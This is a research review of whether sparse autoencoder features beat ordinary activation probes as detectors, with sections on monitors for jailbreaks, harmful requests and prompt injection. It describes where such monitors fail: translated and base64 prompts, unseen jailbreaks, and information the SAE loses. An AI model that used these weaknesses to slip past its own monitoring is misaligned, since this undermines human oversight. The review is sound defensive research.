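The most serious objection to AxBench is that its feature descriptions may be wrong. The positive examples contain the described concept, so if the description is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on a concept it never represented. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains at least part of the poor result. Most of the descriptions were written by gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-4o-mini, both weak by current standards, and they often refer to particular words when the feature may track something more abstract.

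The score of 0.695 therefore reflects the quality of both the feature and its description. This is the right measure for a team without labels, which can find the feature only through its description, but it does not measure how good the features are on their own.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature's description can omit what the feature detects well. They selected the best single feature for each labeled dataset, then had GPT-4o describe it. The best feature for telling whether a place is in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The best feature for the United Kingdom scored 0.978 and had a description about professional roles, locations and organizations. One that detected clickbait headlines with an AUROC of 0.967 was described as representing events and activities in particular settings. Someone searching the descriptions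 for "Italy" or "clickbait" would not have found these features.

A correct description can also mislead by suggesting that a feature is broader than it is. Another feature in that study responds to mentions of living rooms, as its description indicates, and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences it scored 0.64, because it doesn't activate on the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight candidate features for this task by their descriptions. It ranked the living-room feature first and a feature for laboratory equipment last, but the laboratory feature did marginally better than the living-room feature in French.

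Feature descriptions may also tend to be too general. When Tian and colleagues had a language model imitate texts that activate a feature, they first included the feature's description in the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After looking at samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were too general and imprecise. AxBench generates its positive examples from the description alone, so many of them may not activate the feature.

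Choosing features by their descriptions seems to work less well in larger dictionaries. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating feature descriptions, found that descriptions fit less well in larger SAEs. Its explanation is that features in a larger dictionary are narrower, so a slightly inaccurate description is less likely to match the feature. The AxBench scores follow the same pattern. For Gemma-2-2B, where the SAEs had about 16,000 features, the features chosen by description scored 0.735 and 0.755 at the two layers. For Gemma-2-9B, with about 131,000 features, they scored 0.631 and 0.659. The features chosen with labels scored 0.91 to 0.92 in both models.

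This comparison is confounded because the models differ as well as the dictionaries. Bad descriptions may also not be the only cause. Tian and colleagues, who didn't use descriptions in their final test, found that features in larger SAEs were also less likely to activate on texts resembling the features' own examples. Still, if the pattern holds, training a larger SAE may well add rare concepts to the dictionary, but their descriptions would be a less reliable way to find them.

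### Better descriptions and better searches

If bad descriptions cause much of the problem, better ones should help. *FADE* found that stronger language models write better descriptions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) evaluates descriptions much as AxBench does, by having a model read each one and write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. Choosing descriptions that do well on such a test should produce better detectors than choosing ones that merely sound right.

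However, nobody seems to have rerun the AxBench detection test with better descriptions, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Using a stronger model to write the descriptions is unlikely to be enough by itself. GPT-4o wrote the misleading description of the Italy feature, and it was stronger than the models that wrote most of the AxBench descriptions.

Combining several features may help more. To find texts with a given property, such as a certain tone, Jiang and colleagues kept all the features whose descriptions related to the query and ranked texts by their activity on those features. This matched or beat their baselines, including the dense embeddings that search systems commonly use to compare texts. It is the best result here for features chosen by description, which makes sense because SAEs often split a concept across several features. But search tolerates more errors than raising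 an alarm does, since a few good results at the top can be enough. Embeddings are also a weaker baseline than a probe trained on examples of the property. They also rewrote some of the descriptions for their analyses and used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than either Gemma, so it's hard to say what produced the good result.

Other researchers who start from a named concept have used labels instead. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared methods for steering toward concepts such as animals and countries. They chose SAE features by how well each feature's activity correlated with labels for the concept. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) searched for features in an image generator. The labels came from a second model that marked which parts of each image showed the concept, so no person had to make them.

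### Other detectors that need only a description

The same is true of AxBench. All 144 examples per concept were synthetic, and gpt-4o-mini wrote the positive ones from the concept's description for less than a cent per concept. Difference-in-means therefore started from the same one-line description as the feature and required no more human labeling. For concepts like these, asking a language model to write examples works much better than looking up a feature that matches the description.

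The prompted language model used no training examples and scored 0.929. Its drawback as a monitor is that it must be run on every text, whereas a probe reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway. The prompted model's F1 also fell to between 0.44 and 0.50 with 1% positives, which was better than the described features but well below difference-in-means.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested an "activation oracle", a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation vector. They asked it whether the text involved the concept, and it scored 0.877 on their ten concepts. Its score fell to 0.756 against hard negatives, which suggests that it relied partly on superficial cues, but it still beat the feature chosen by its description.

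Wu and colleagues also generated detectors directly from concept descriptions. They used synthetic examples to learn a direction for each of about 16,000 concepts, holding out the 500 test concepts. They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to predict a concept's direction from its description. On the test concepts, the predicted directions had an AUROC of 0.945 at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 0.965 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE features with those descriptions had AUROCs of 0.755 and 0.631 at the same layers.

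This comes close to what people hoped SAEs would provide, a detector for a new concept that needs no examples of it. The method still needs labeled data, but only once and for other concepts. The test was probably easy, because the list of concepts contains many near-duplicates. At least five entries, for example, concern error messages in code, so the training set may have included concepts very similar to a held-out one. Nobody knows whether the method would work for a concept unlike anything on the list.

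All of these alternatives depend on a language model that can recognize the concept or write examples of it. That is a safe assumption for JSON but much less safe for strategic deception, because an example of lying written by a model may have little in common with what happens inside a model that is actually trying to deceive someone.

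## SAE probes against ordinary probes on 113 datasets

A team that can't rely on a language model to write its examples has to work with the few labels it can collect. An SAE should help most in this situation if choosing from a list of features takes fewer labels than fitting a dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by training SAE probes and dense probes on the same examples and varying the number of examples.

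Four of them had been more optimistic in a 2024 blog post titled "SAE Probing: What Is It Good For? Absolutely Something!" In the 2025 paper, they wrote that some of their early conclusions in favor of SAEs no longer held once they compared SAEs with proper baselines.

### How the comparison worked

Each of the 113 datasets pairs texts with answers to a yes-or-no question about them. The questions include whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, whether one sentence follows logically from another and whether a message is spam. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. A few datasets concern toxic or hateful language, but none involves a model deceiving anyone.

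The SAE probes were k-sparse, meaning each used at most $k$ SAE features. The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on every text and passed the last token's layer 20 activation through an SAE. They selected the $k$ features whose average activity differed most between the classes, then fitted a logistic regression on those features with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many weights to zero.

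The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations: a dense logistic regression, a regression on the activations' main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbor classifier that copies the labels of the most similar training examples, a collection of small decision trees (XGBoost), and a small neural network. Each method had ten candidate settings.

Before the main comparison, the researchers trained probes on all the available SAEs for this layer. Probes improved as $k$ grew and when the SAE let more features be active at once, but dictionary size made little difference. The improvement with $k$ fits poorly with the hope that an SAE isolates each concept in one feature, because adding more features should then help very little.

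The researchers continued with the least sparse SAE at each of three sizes (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features) and used $k = 16$ and $k = 128$, giving six SAE probes per dataset. They based these choices on test scores, which gave the SAEs a slight advantage.

### Choosing a probe without the test set

Comparing the highest test score among six SAE probes with the highest among five baselines would be unfair to the baselines. Every test score is partly luck, so the larger group is more likely to contain a score that is high by chance.

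Suppose all eleven probes have a true AUROC of 0.90. On a test set of 50 positive and 50 negative examples, each measured score has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of eleven scores would be about 0.01 higher on average than the best of five. Adding the six SAE probes would therefore seem to help even if they contributed nothing. In practice the effect is smaller, because the errors are correlated and most of the test sets were larger.

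Kantamneni and colleagues avoided the problem with what they call the "quiver of arrows". Someone choosing a probe in practice has a set of methods (the quiver) and can compare them only on validation data, the part of the labeled data held back from training. Let $V(m)$ be the validation AUROC of method $m$ and $T(m)$ its test AUROC. From a set of methods $M$, this person picks

$$m^*(M) = \arg\max_{m \in M} V(m)$$

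If $B$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain from having SAE probes available is

$$T(m^*(B \cup S)) - T(m^*(B))$$

The gain can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.93 and 0.88. Someone who chooses by validation score will pick the SAE probe, and their test score will be 0.02 lower than with the baseline.

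The researchers couldn't use this method for label noise or distribution shift because the validation data would be misleading. In those conditions, they instead compared a single SAE probe directly with dense logistic regression.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Quiver | Slight loss |
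| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test data | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

### Few, unbalanced and wrong labels

Under standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the set of candidate probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected this, because an SAE discards some information and a dense probe can do well without one when it has enough labels.

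The test with few labels matters most for the cost of labeling. The researchers tried 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples and found no meaningful average gain from SAE probes at any size.

With three or fewer training examples, there were too few to hold any back for validation, so the researchers chose a method by its performance on the training examples. With 4 to 12 examples, they repeatedly held back two. Most methods had perfect validation scores at these sizes, and the researchers broke ties in favor of an SAE probe, so how often SAE probes were selected at these sizes means little.

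The average test score is still informative. When the tie rule applied, it replaced a baseline with an SAE probe, usually one with 128 features from the smallest dictionary. If SAE probes were much better than baselines when labels are scarce, these replacements should have raised the average, but they didn't.

This result suggests why a long list of features is less helpful than it sounds. With one positive and one negative example, ranking the features picks out the ones that happen to differ most between the two texts, and most of these will have nothing to do with the concept. A dense probe has the same problem, but ranking the features doesn't solve it. The result doesn't refute the counting argument for features, because that argument was about choosing a single feature with a fixed rule, while the probes here chose 16 or 128 features and then fitted weights to them.

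In the imbalance test, the researchers varied the share of positive examples in both the training and the test data. SAE probes scored best on the validation data more often when the imbalance was extreme, but again there was no average gain. This is discouraging for monitoring, where harmful examples are usually rare.

For label noise, the researchers compared logistic regression with a 128-feature probe from the smallest SAE. The SAE probe scored higher on many individual datasets but did poorly as the noise increased. (No method can learn from labels when 50% are flipped, because they contain no information.) On average, using a small set of meaningful features did not keep the probe from fitting wrong labels, although the researchers did find one feature that was better than a trained probe at spotting wrongly labeled sentences in a grammar dataset.

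Despite these averages, SAE probes did beat ordinary probes on some datasets. To benefit, a team would have to know in advance which datasets those are, and the validation data didn't predict them reliably enough to raise the average.

### Was the test unfair to SAEs?

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the quiver puts SAE probes at some disadvantage, because adding six probes gives six more chances to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. They therefore also compared the test scores of logistic regression directly with those of the SAE probe that had done best under standard conditions. The SAE probe's average was lower in every condition, so the selection procedure doesn't explain the result.

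Critics have also objected to using layer 20 for every task. The researchers picked that layer because the baselines did best there, but a model may represent a given concept with one or two clear features at some other layer. At layer 20, a dense probe could still combine many weakly related directions, while a probe limited to 16 features might not include enough of them. A fairer quiver would include each method at several layers. This could well have helped the SAE probes on some tasks, though nothing in the results indicates it would have changed the averages much.

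The choice of model seems to matter less. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a different type of SAE, SAE probes again gave no average gain under standard conditions, with few labels, with imbalance or with noise. Under standard conditions, they did clearly better on a few datasets, which had not happened with Gemma.

A more basic objection is that even a perfect SAE might not beat ordinary probes. Many of the 113 datasets test for properties that a language model wouldn't need to represent as a single concept, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that even the model's "true" features might give a probe only a mild advantage. That would make the results a poor measure of how well SAEs recover a model's concepts. It wouldn't make SAE probes more useful to a safety team, which has to detect the concept it cares about whether or not the model has a feature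 for it.

### Why the living-room feature failed in French

To test whether SAE features generalize better, the researchers trained probes on unaltered examples from eight tasks and evaluated them on 300 altered examples per task. For three tasks, the test examples were in another language. Three others asked about historical figures, whose names were altered or replaced with those of cartoon characters in the test data. For the last two, the test examples came from existing, harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests.

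SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression. The researchers chose this SAE because its features had published descriptions, but it was not the best available for probing. It let fewer features be active at once than another SAE of the same size, and a less sparse SAE might have narrowed the gap.

To find out what went wrong, they examined probes that used only eight features. Either the features were picking up accidental patterns in the training data, or they were relevant features that stopped working on the new data. The task of detecting the phrase "living room" shows some of both. These are four of the eight features, with their AUROC on English sentences and on French translations:

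| Feature description (shortened) | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Locations and indoor spaces | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The feature for computer systems seems to have fit the training data by coincidence. It separated the English sentences well but did slightly worse than guessing in French. Someone who knew the task might have discarded it after reading its description.

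The failure of the living-room feature is more serious because its description gave no sign of the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate "living room" into 15 languages, and the English phrase activated the feature more strongly than any of the translations. The feature apparently represents something closer to the English words than to the idea of a living room. More English labels would not have revealed this, since the feature made almost no mistakes on English text.

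The researchers also tested whether they could fix the probes by removing suspicious features and keeping only those whose descriptions o1 had ranked as most relevant. Going from eight features to one raised the AUROC on the new data by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for logical entailment. On the third task, identifying politicians, a probe needed all eight features. These improvements were much smaller than the drop in performance caused by the new data, so the researchers concluded that the main problem was the failure of the relevant features themselves to generalize, rather than accidental patterns.

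This is evidence against the claim that features generalize better from the same labels, but it comes from only eight tasks, and only three of them involved a change of language. A feature that responds to a concept in many languages would have given a different result.

### Pooling over the whole prompt

All of these probes use only the last token. Anthropic's preliminary study of classifiers, which found a slight advantage for SAE features, used every token in the prompt. It took the maximum of each feature over all tokens (max-pooling) and, for the baseline, did the same with each dimension of the raw activations.

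Max-pooling makes sense for features because, if a feature represents explosives, its maximum shows whether the prompt mentions explosives anywhere. A single dimension of the raw activations usually has no such meaning, so its maximum combines unrelated information from different tokens. The baseline in Anthropic's study was therefore weaker than it looked.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a better one. An attention-pooled probe learns two directions, $q$ and $v$. For activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ on the tokens of a prompt, it computes

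$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

The direction $v$ measures the concept on each token, as in an ordinary linear probe, and $q$ sets each token's weight. The probe can learn to give the most weight to the few relevant tokens, and it can measure the concept along any direction.

On a random sample of datasets, last-token SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 2.2% of the time. With max-pooled features, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers also gave the baselines attention pooling and used validation data to choose between the last-token and pooled versions, so most of the apparent advantage of SAE features came from using more of the prompt.

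These percentages are based on few datasets. They correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although the paper reports a sample of 60. If the sample was 46, the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five datasets.

Later work gives independent evidence that other probes can outperform the last-token logistic regression baseline. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested attention probes with an added small neural network on the same model and 12 of the same datasets. The new probe had a median AUROC of about 0.975, compared with 0.944 for the logistic regression of Kantamneni and colleagues. On a dataset of everyday moral judgments, the new probe scored 0.94, compared with 0.86 for the attention probe in the earlier paper.

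The DeepMind researchers also trained a linear probe, but its median was only 0.814, which they attribute to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Two linear probes on the same datasets thus differed by 0.13, more than the usual difference between SAE probes and dense ones, so a poorly tuned baseline can easily make SAE features look useful.

### A study in which SAE features won

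*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It tested classifiers for jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages, using Gemma models and SAEs from the same public collection.

They used every feature in the dictionary instead of selecting a few. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens, then replaced sums above 1 with 1 and all others with 0. They fitted a logistic regression to the resulting binary values. Their baselines were a classifier on the model's last-token activations and one on weighted word counts.

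Binarized features beat both baselines on most tasks. When the researchers trained on 10% to 100% of the toxic language dataset, binarized features had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for last-token activations and 0.75 to 0.80 for small sets of features selected the way Kantamneni and colleagues did.

This consistent advantage at equal numbers of labels supports the claim that SAE probes need fewer labels. However, the ranges don't show the advantage growing as labels become scarcer, which we would expect if the features were making up for missing labels. Even the smallest training sets contained a tenth of a dataset, so the comparison didn't test probes trained on only a handful of examples.

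The last-token baseline is the main weakness. The SAE classifier used the whole text, while the classifier on activations had only what the model had carried forward to the final token. The SAE features also beat a word-count baseline that used the whole text, but that baseline didn't have the model's activations. The comparison has no attention-pooled probe, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the SAE. Summing feature activity over the text also makes more features pass the threshold in longer texts, so the classifier may have learned something from length.

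Kantamneni and colleagues binarized their own max-pooled features, with the same threshold of 1, and found that this made the probes worse. But they took the maximum instead of the sum and used 128 features instead of the whole dictionary, so both results can be right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that the studies differ in how they combined tokens, which features they used, how they trained the classifier and what they compared it with. It also warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, since Kantamneni and colleagues tested pooled features too.

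The two studies' results on transfer between languages are closer than their conclusions suggest. When Gallifant and colleagues trained a classifier on English toxicity data and tested it on Spanish, Russian or German, its F1 was 15% to 20% lower than that of a classifier trained in the target language. The full set of binarized features produced the highest individual scores in the transfer tests, but the small selected sets scored higher on average and varied less. The features transferred usefully to other languages, but full accuracy still required labels in each language.

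### Do newer SAEs do better?

The SAEs in these studies date from 2024, so better training methods might have changed the result. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B. The newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The 113 datasets have since become a standing benchmark called sae-probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the benchmark as scoring a logistic regression restricted to a fixed number of features. Developers mostly use it to compare SAEs with each other, so a better score doesn't mean an SAE probe beats a dense one.

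*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tested a new SAE design that learns to transform the activations before looking for features in them. It beat older SAEs on the SAEBench benchmark but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets. As in the original study, less sparse SAEs made better probes. The best version on these datasets allowed 320 active features per token, while the others allowed 40, 80 or 160.

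Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues. They tested the 113 datasets only under standard conditions, without reducing the number of labels or adding noise. They also limited their baseline on raw activations to as many dimensions as the SAE probe had features. This limit is fair for testing where information is concentrated, but it makes the baseline much weaker than a dense probe that uses every dimension.

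*Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents another new method, which aims to find the same features each time it is trained. Ordinary SAEs may not, so a team that retrains one could lose the feature it uses as a detector. On the 113 datasets, with one or five features, the new method performed about as well as the strongest SAEs. It may make a chosen feature more dependable, but it doesn't make the feature a better detector.

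### Recent tests with very few labels

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of labels directly. They trained SAEs on the average activation over a passage instead of on single tokens. In the most successful version, the SAE predicted the average activation of a neighboring passage from the same document, which favors features for the passage's subject over features for particular words. They then trained classifiers to sort scientific papers into eight fields, with 1 to 256 labeled papers per field.

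The new SAE had the best average accuracy over these label counts. It also did best on papers from later years, at 82.9%. But Wang and colleagues compared it only with other SAEs in this test. The result suggests that how an SAE is trained affects how many labels a probe needs, but it does not show whether a dense probe on the same averaged activations would need more.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for the Qwen family of models, reports that a toxicity classifier kept about 99% of its performance when the researchers used only 10% of the labeled data to find its features. This again shows that features can be found with less data than the researchers started with, but it is little evidence that they require less data than a dense probe. A dense probe might also lose very little performance with 10% of the data if the original dataset was larger than necessary.

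*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tests the most realistic version of scarcity, in which a team has 1 to 10 examples of the behavior it wants to catch but plenty of ordinary ones. The researchers trained 13 kinds of probe, including dense, attention and SAE probes, to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Each training set contained either equal numbers of spam and normal messages or the few spam messages plus 1,750 normal ones.

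For the five best kinds of probe, the extra normal messages raised the AUROC by 0.045 on average and the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate by 9 percentage points. With 50 to 150 spam messages, the benefit nearly disappeared. The AUROC rose by a similar amount on an honesty benchmark. On spam text messages, a kind of spam absent from the training data, the extra examples raised the AUROC slightly but lowered the share caught. Ordinary examples are usually much easier to collect than harmful ones, and any kind of probe can use them, so adding them can save labels without an SAE.

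SAE probes did make better use of large amounts of synthetic data. The researchers had gpt-4o-mini write additional spam messages based on the real ones. On average, doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the other probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated messages, but SAE probes kept improving. Their 1,024 selected features may have made them less sensitive to that style, though the test covered only spam, which is easy for a language model to imitate.

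## Tests on harmful requests

Harmful requests are harder to detect than spam because they may use the same words as harmless ones. Three studies compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations for this task. Anthropic released a preliminary study of bioweapons prompts in October 2024, Google DeepMind published a study of harmful requests and jailbreaks in March 2025, and the SAEGuardBench benchmark appeared in 2026.

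All three studies trained both kinds of probe on plenty of labeled examples, and none tested them with few labels. Their results can therefore show whether using features improves generalization from the same labels, but not whether it reduces the number of labels needed.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

Bricken and colleagues trained logistic regressions to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several synthetic sets and one set written by people. They asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's early experiments, presented at a lab meeting.

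Three choices improved the results for features. The researchers trained the SAE on text with extra biology so it would learn more detailed biology features. They max-pooled the features over the whole prompt. They also kept the format consistent. If the language model had learned from conversations with human and assistant tags, the SAE's training text and the classifier's prompts needed those tags too.

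With these choices, features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic test sets, or slightly better, both for a small 18-layer model and for an SAE with a million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. On the human-written prompts, the advantage disappeared. Last-token activations beat the pooled versions in the small model, and raw activations slightly beat features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

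Results on the human-written prompts are probably a better indication of how a monitor would perform in use, because the features may have partly fitted the style of the synthetic prompts. Pooling also gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and so more chances to learn quirks of the training data. The extra biology text was also synthetic, and it improved scores on every test set except the human-written one.

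The best evidence that features generalize better than raw activations is a test on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Features had an AUROC of 0.96 on this set and raw activations 0.90, a larger gap than on the original prompts. In one example, a biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier gave different answers for the normal English and text-message shorthand versions of the question, while the feature classifier classified both as harmless.

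This result does favor features, but it comes from one test set and a comparison with a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. In the 113-dataset study, attention pooling removed most of the advantage of pooled features.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the full activations. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes features less active than they should be, which leaves a remnant of each feature in the residual. If so, a classifier can recognize these prompts from many parts of the activation, and a good score for features is weak evidence of how well the SAE separates concepts.

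The researchers also tried small decision trees, which were easier to understand but less accurate than logistic regression. One tree used only three features, which responded to dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. So a request about bioweapons may be a combination of a few concepts that an SAE can learn. Bricken and colleagues still concluded that features add a lot of complexity and that raw activations may be preferable when performance matters most.

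### DeepMind's test with new jailbreaks

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) studied harmful intent of any kind, using the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a harmful request was labeled harmful even if a jailbreak made the model comply.

The team expected a dense probe to do better on data like its training data. But they expected a probe limited to a few features to do better on new kinds of data, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They built the training and test sets to check this.

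| | Training data | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Prompts that only look toxic, and an internal set of chats |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a computer-generated suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless tasks on harmful text | Count the words, or ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals, or find synonyms |
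| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The harmless tasks make it harder for a probe to succeed by looking for harmful words. For example, a request to count the words in a sentence about bombs is harmless, even though it contains the same sentence as a harmful request. To make the test harder, the team also tended to put weaker jailbreaks in the training data and stronger ones in the test data.

The training set was about four times the size of the largest one in the 113-dataset study. With that many labels, the dense probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and on held-out data of the same kind, and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test.

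Single features did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes with several features fit it and were nearly perfect on held-out data of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution test. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The post is inconsistent about how many features a probe needs. Its summary says about 20 features are enough to fit the training data, while the results section says five or more largely close the gap to the dense probe. These statements may refer to different standards, since the results section adds that a small gap generally remained. The summary also calls single features "much worse", but the results section says the best single feature from an improved SAE sometimes came close to the dense probe. In both accounts, features didn't match the dense probe on new data.

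The improved SAE was fine-tuned on chat data because the original had learned from ordinary text and might have lacked features specific to conversations. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap. The team then tried training an SAE on chat data from scratch, resetting some of the features before fine-tuning, and adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data. None of these made a clear further difference.

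The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Such a probe isn't practical, but it shows whether the SAE preserves the information a detector needs. The table shows how much worse these probes perform than a dense probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Training data | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
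| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Using SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations caused a negligible loss in probe performance on data resembling the training set. On the out-of-distribution test, the probe put about 1 in 1,000 pairs in the wrong order with the original activations and 40 to 50 in 1,000 with reconstructions. A team that tested its SAE only on data resembling the training set would have missed this problem.

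### Why might features transfer worse?

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that the SAE had a feature or a small group of features for each one. They suggest several ways this could be wrong:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help a sparse probe. It may also depend on the values of whoever wrote the labeling rules, though then it is surprising that the dense probe generalized so well.
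- The SAE may lack some of the relevant features or have learned distorted versions of them.
- False cues may have features too. Limiting a probe to a few features then gives it no particular reason to choose the right ones.

The team guessed that a mix of these was responsible. The reconstruction test is good evidence that the SAE loses relevant information. The probe in that test could use every direction in the reconstruction, so a limit on the number of features can't explain its lower score.

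Further experiments could distinguish between the other explanations. For example, researchers could compare a probe on 20 features with a probe on the whole dictionary. If the larger probe transferred much better, that would suggest that harmful intent depends on many features.

Testing a different encoder could show whether the SAE has learned the right directions but computes their activations poorly. In a toy example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, an SAE couldn't reconstruct a new combination of familiar concepts even with full supervision, while their slower optimization method could. A harmful request inside an unfamiliar jailbreak may be a similar new combination. If the slower method closed the gap on DeepMind's data while using the same dictionary, that would show that the encoder caused the gap. But the same theory predicts that linear probes should perform poorly on new combinations,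 and DeepMind's dense probe didn't.

One reader of the DeepMind post suggested predicting the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. The SAE might have learned the model's concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the datasets. If features predicted refusals better than they predicted the labels, that would support this idea.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind's experiment showed less about SAEs than the team believed. He thought that even with a perfect SAE, sparse probes might not generalize much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and the arguments for expecting this were weak. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those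 features.

Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that he would have been satisfied if features had performed nearly as well as the dense probe. He took the size of the gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept or because the SAE was poor. The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone choosing a detector. If Marks is right, the gap is weaker evidence of a flaw in the SAE, but it also gives less reason to expect sparse probes to generalize well with better SAEs.

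The DeepMind team decided to deprioritize fundamental SAE research for the time being. The probing results alone would not have been enough for this decision, but the team also cited the 113-dataset study, the poor steering results in AxBench and another group's failure to use SAEs to remove knowledge from a model. They speculated that the field was over-invested in SAEs, but still expected features to help with exploring unexplained behavior. They had used features themselves to find false cues in the training data and remove them, and this cleaning probably helped the dense probe in the comparison.

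### Two larger benchmarks

*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) introduced SAEGuardBench to test whether the problem extends beyond one model and one SAE. The benchmark compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a stricter test of generalization. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email that the model has to process. Fomin held out each dataset in turn, trained a probe on all the others and tested it on the one it had not seen. (For this test, Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17.)

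| Benchmark | Model | Measure | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEGuardBench | Gemma-2-2B | AUROC | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| SAEGuardBench | Gemma-3-4B | AUROC | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| SAEGuardBench | Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| SAEGuardBench | Llama-3.3-70B | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| Held-out datasets | Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Held-out datasets | Gemma-3-27B | Accuracy | 68.3% | 76.2% |
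| Held-out datasets | Llama-3.3-70B | Accuracy | 83.0% | 81.2% |

Raw activations won on every model in SAEGuardBench. Trying other layers, wider SAEs, nonlinear classifiers and tests of transfer didn't remove the gap.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The score of 0.477 for Llama-3.1-8B is slightly worse than guessing, whereas Fomin's SAE probe scored 0.838 on the instruction-tuned version of that model, though with different test data. The low score may therefore reflect a problem with that particular SAE or with the prompt format, which Bricken and colleagues found to matter. On Llama-3.3-70B, the difference between features and raw activations was small in both benchmarks.

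Rahman attributes the gap to the SAE's training objective. Reconstructing directions along which activations vary only slightly does little to reduce the training loss, even if those directions separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. In an analysis of the directions related to safety, one component accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstructions but 58% of the variance in what the SAE left out.

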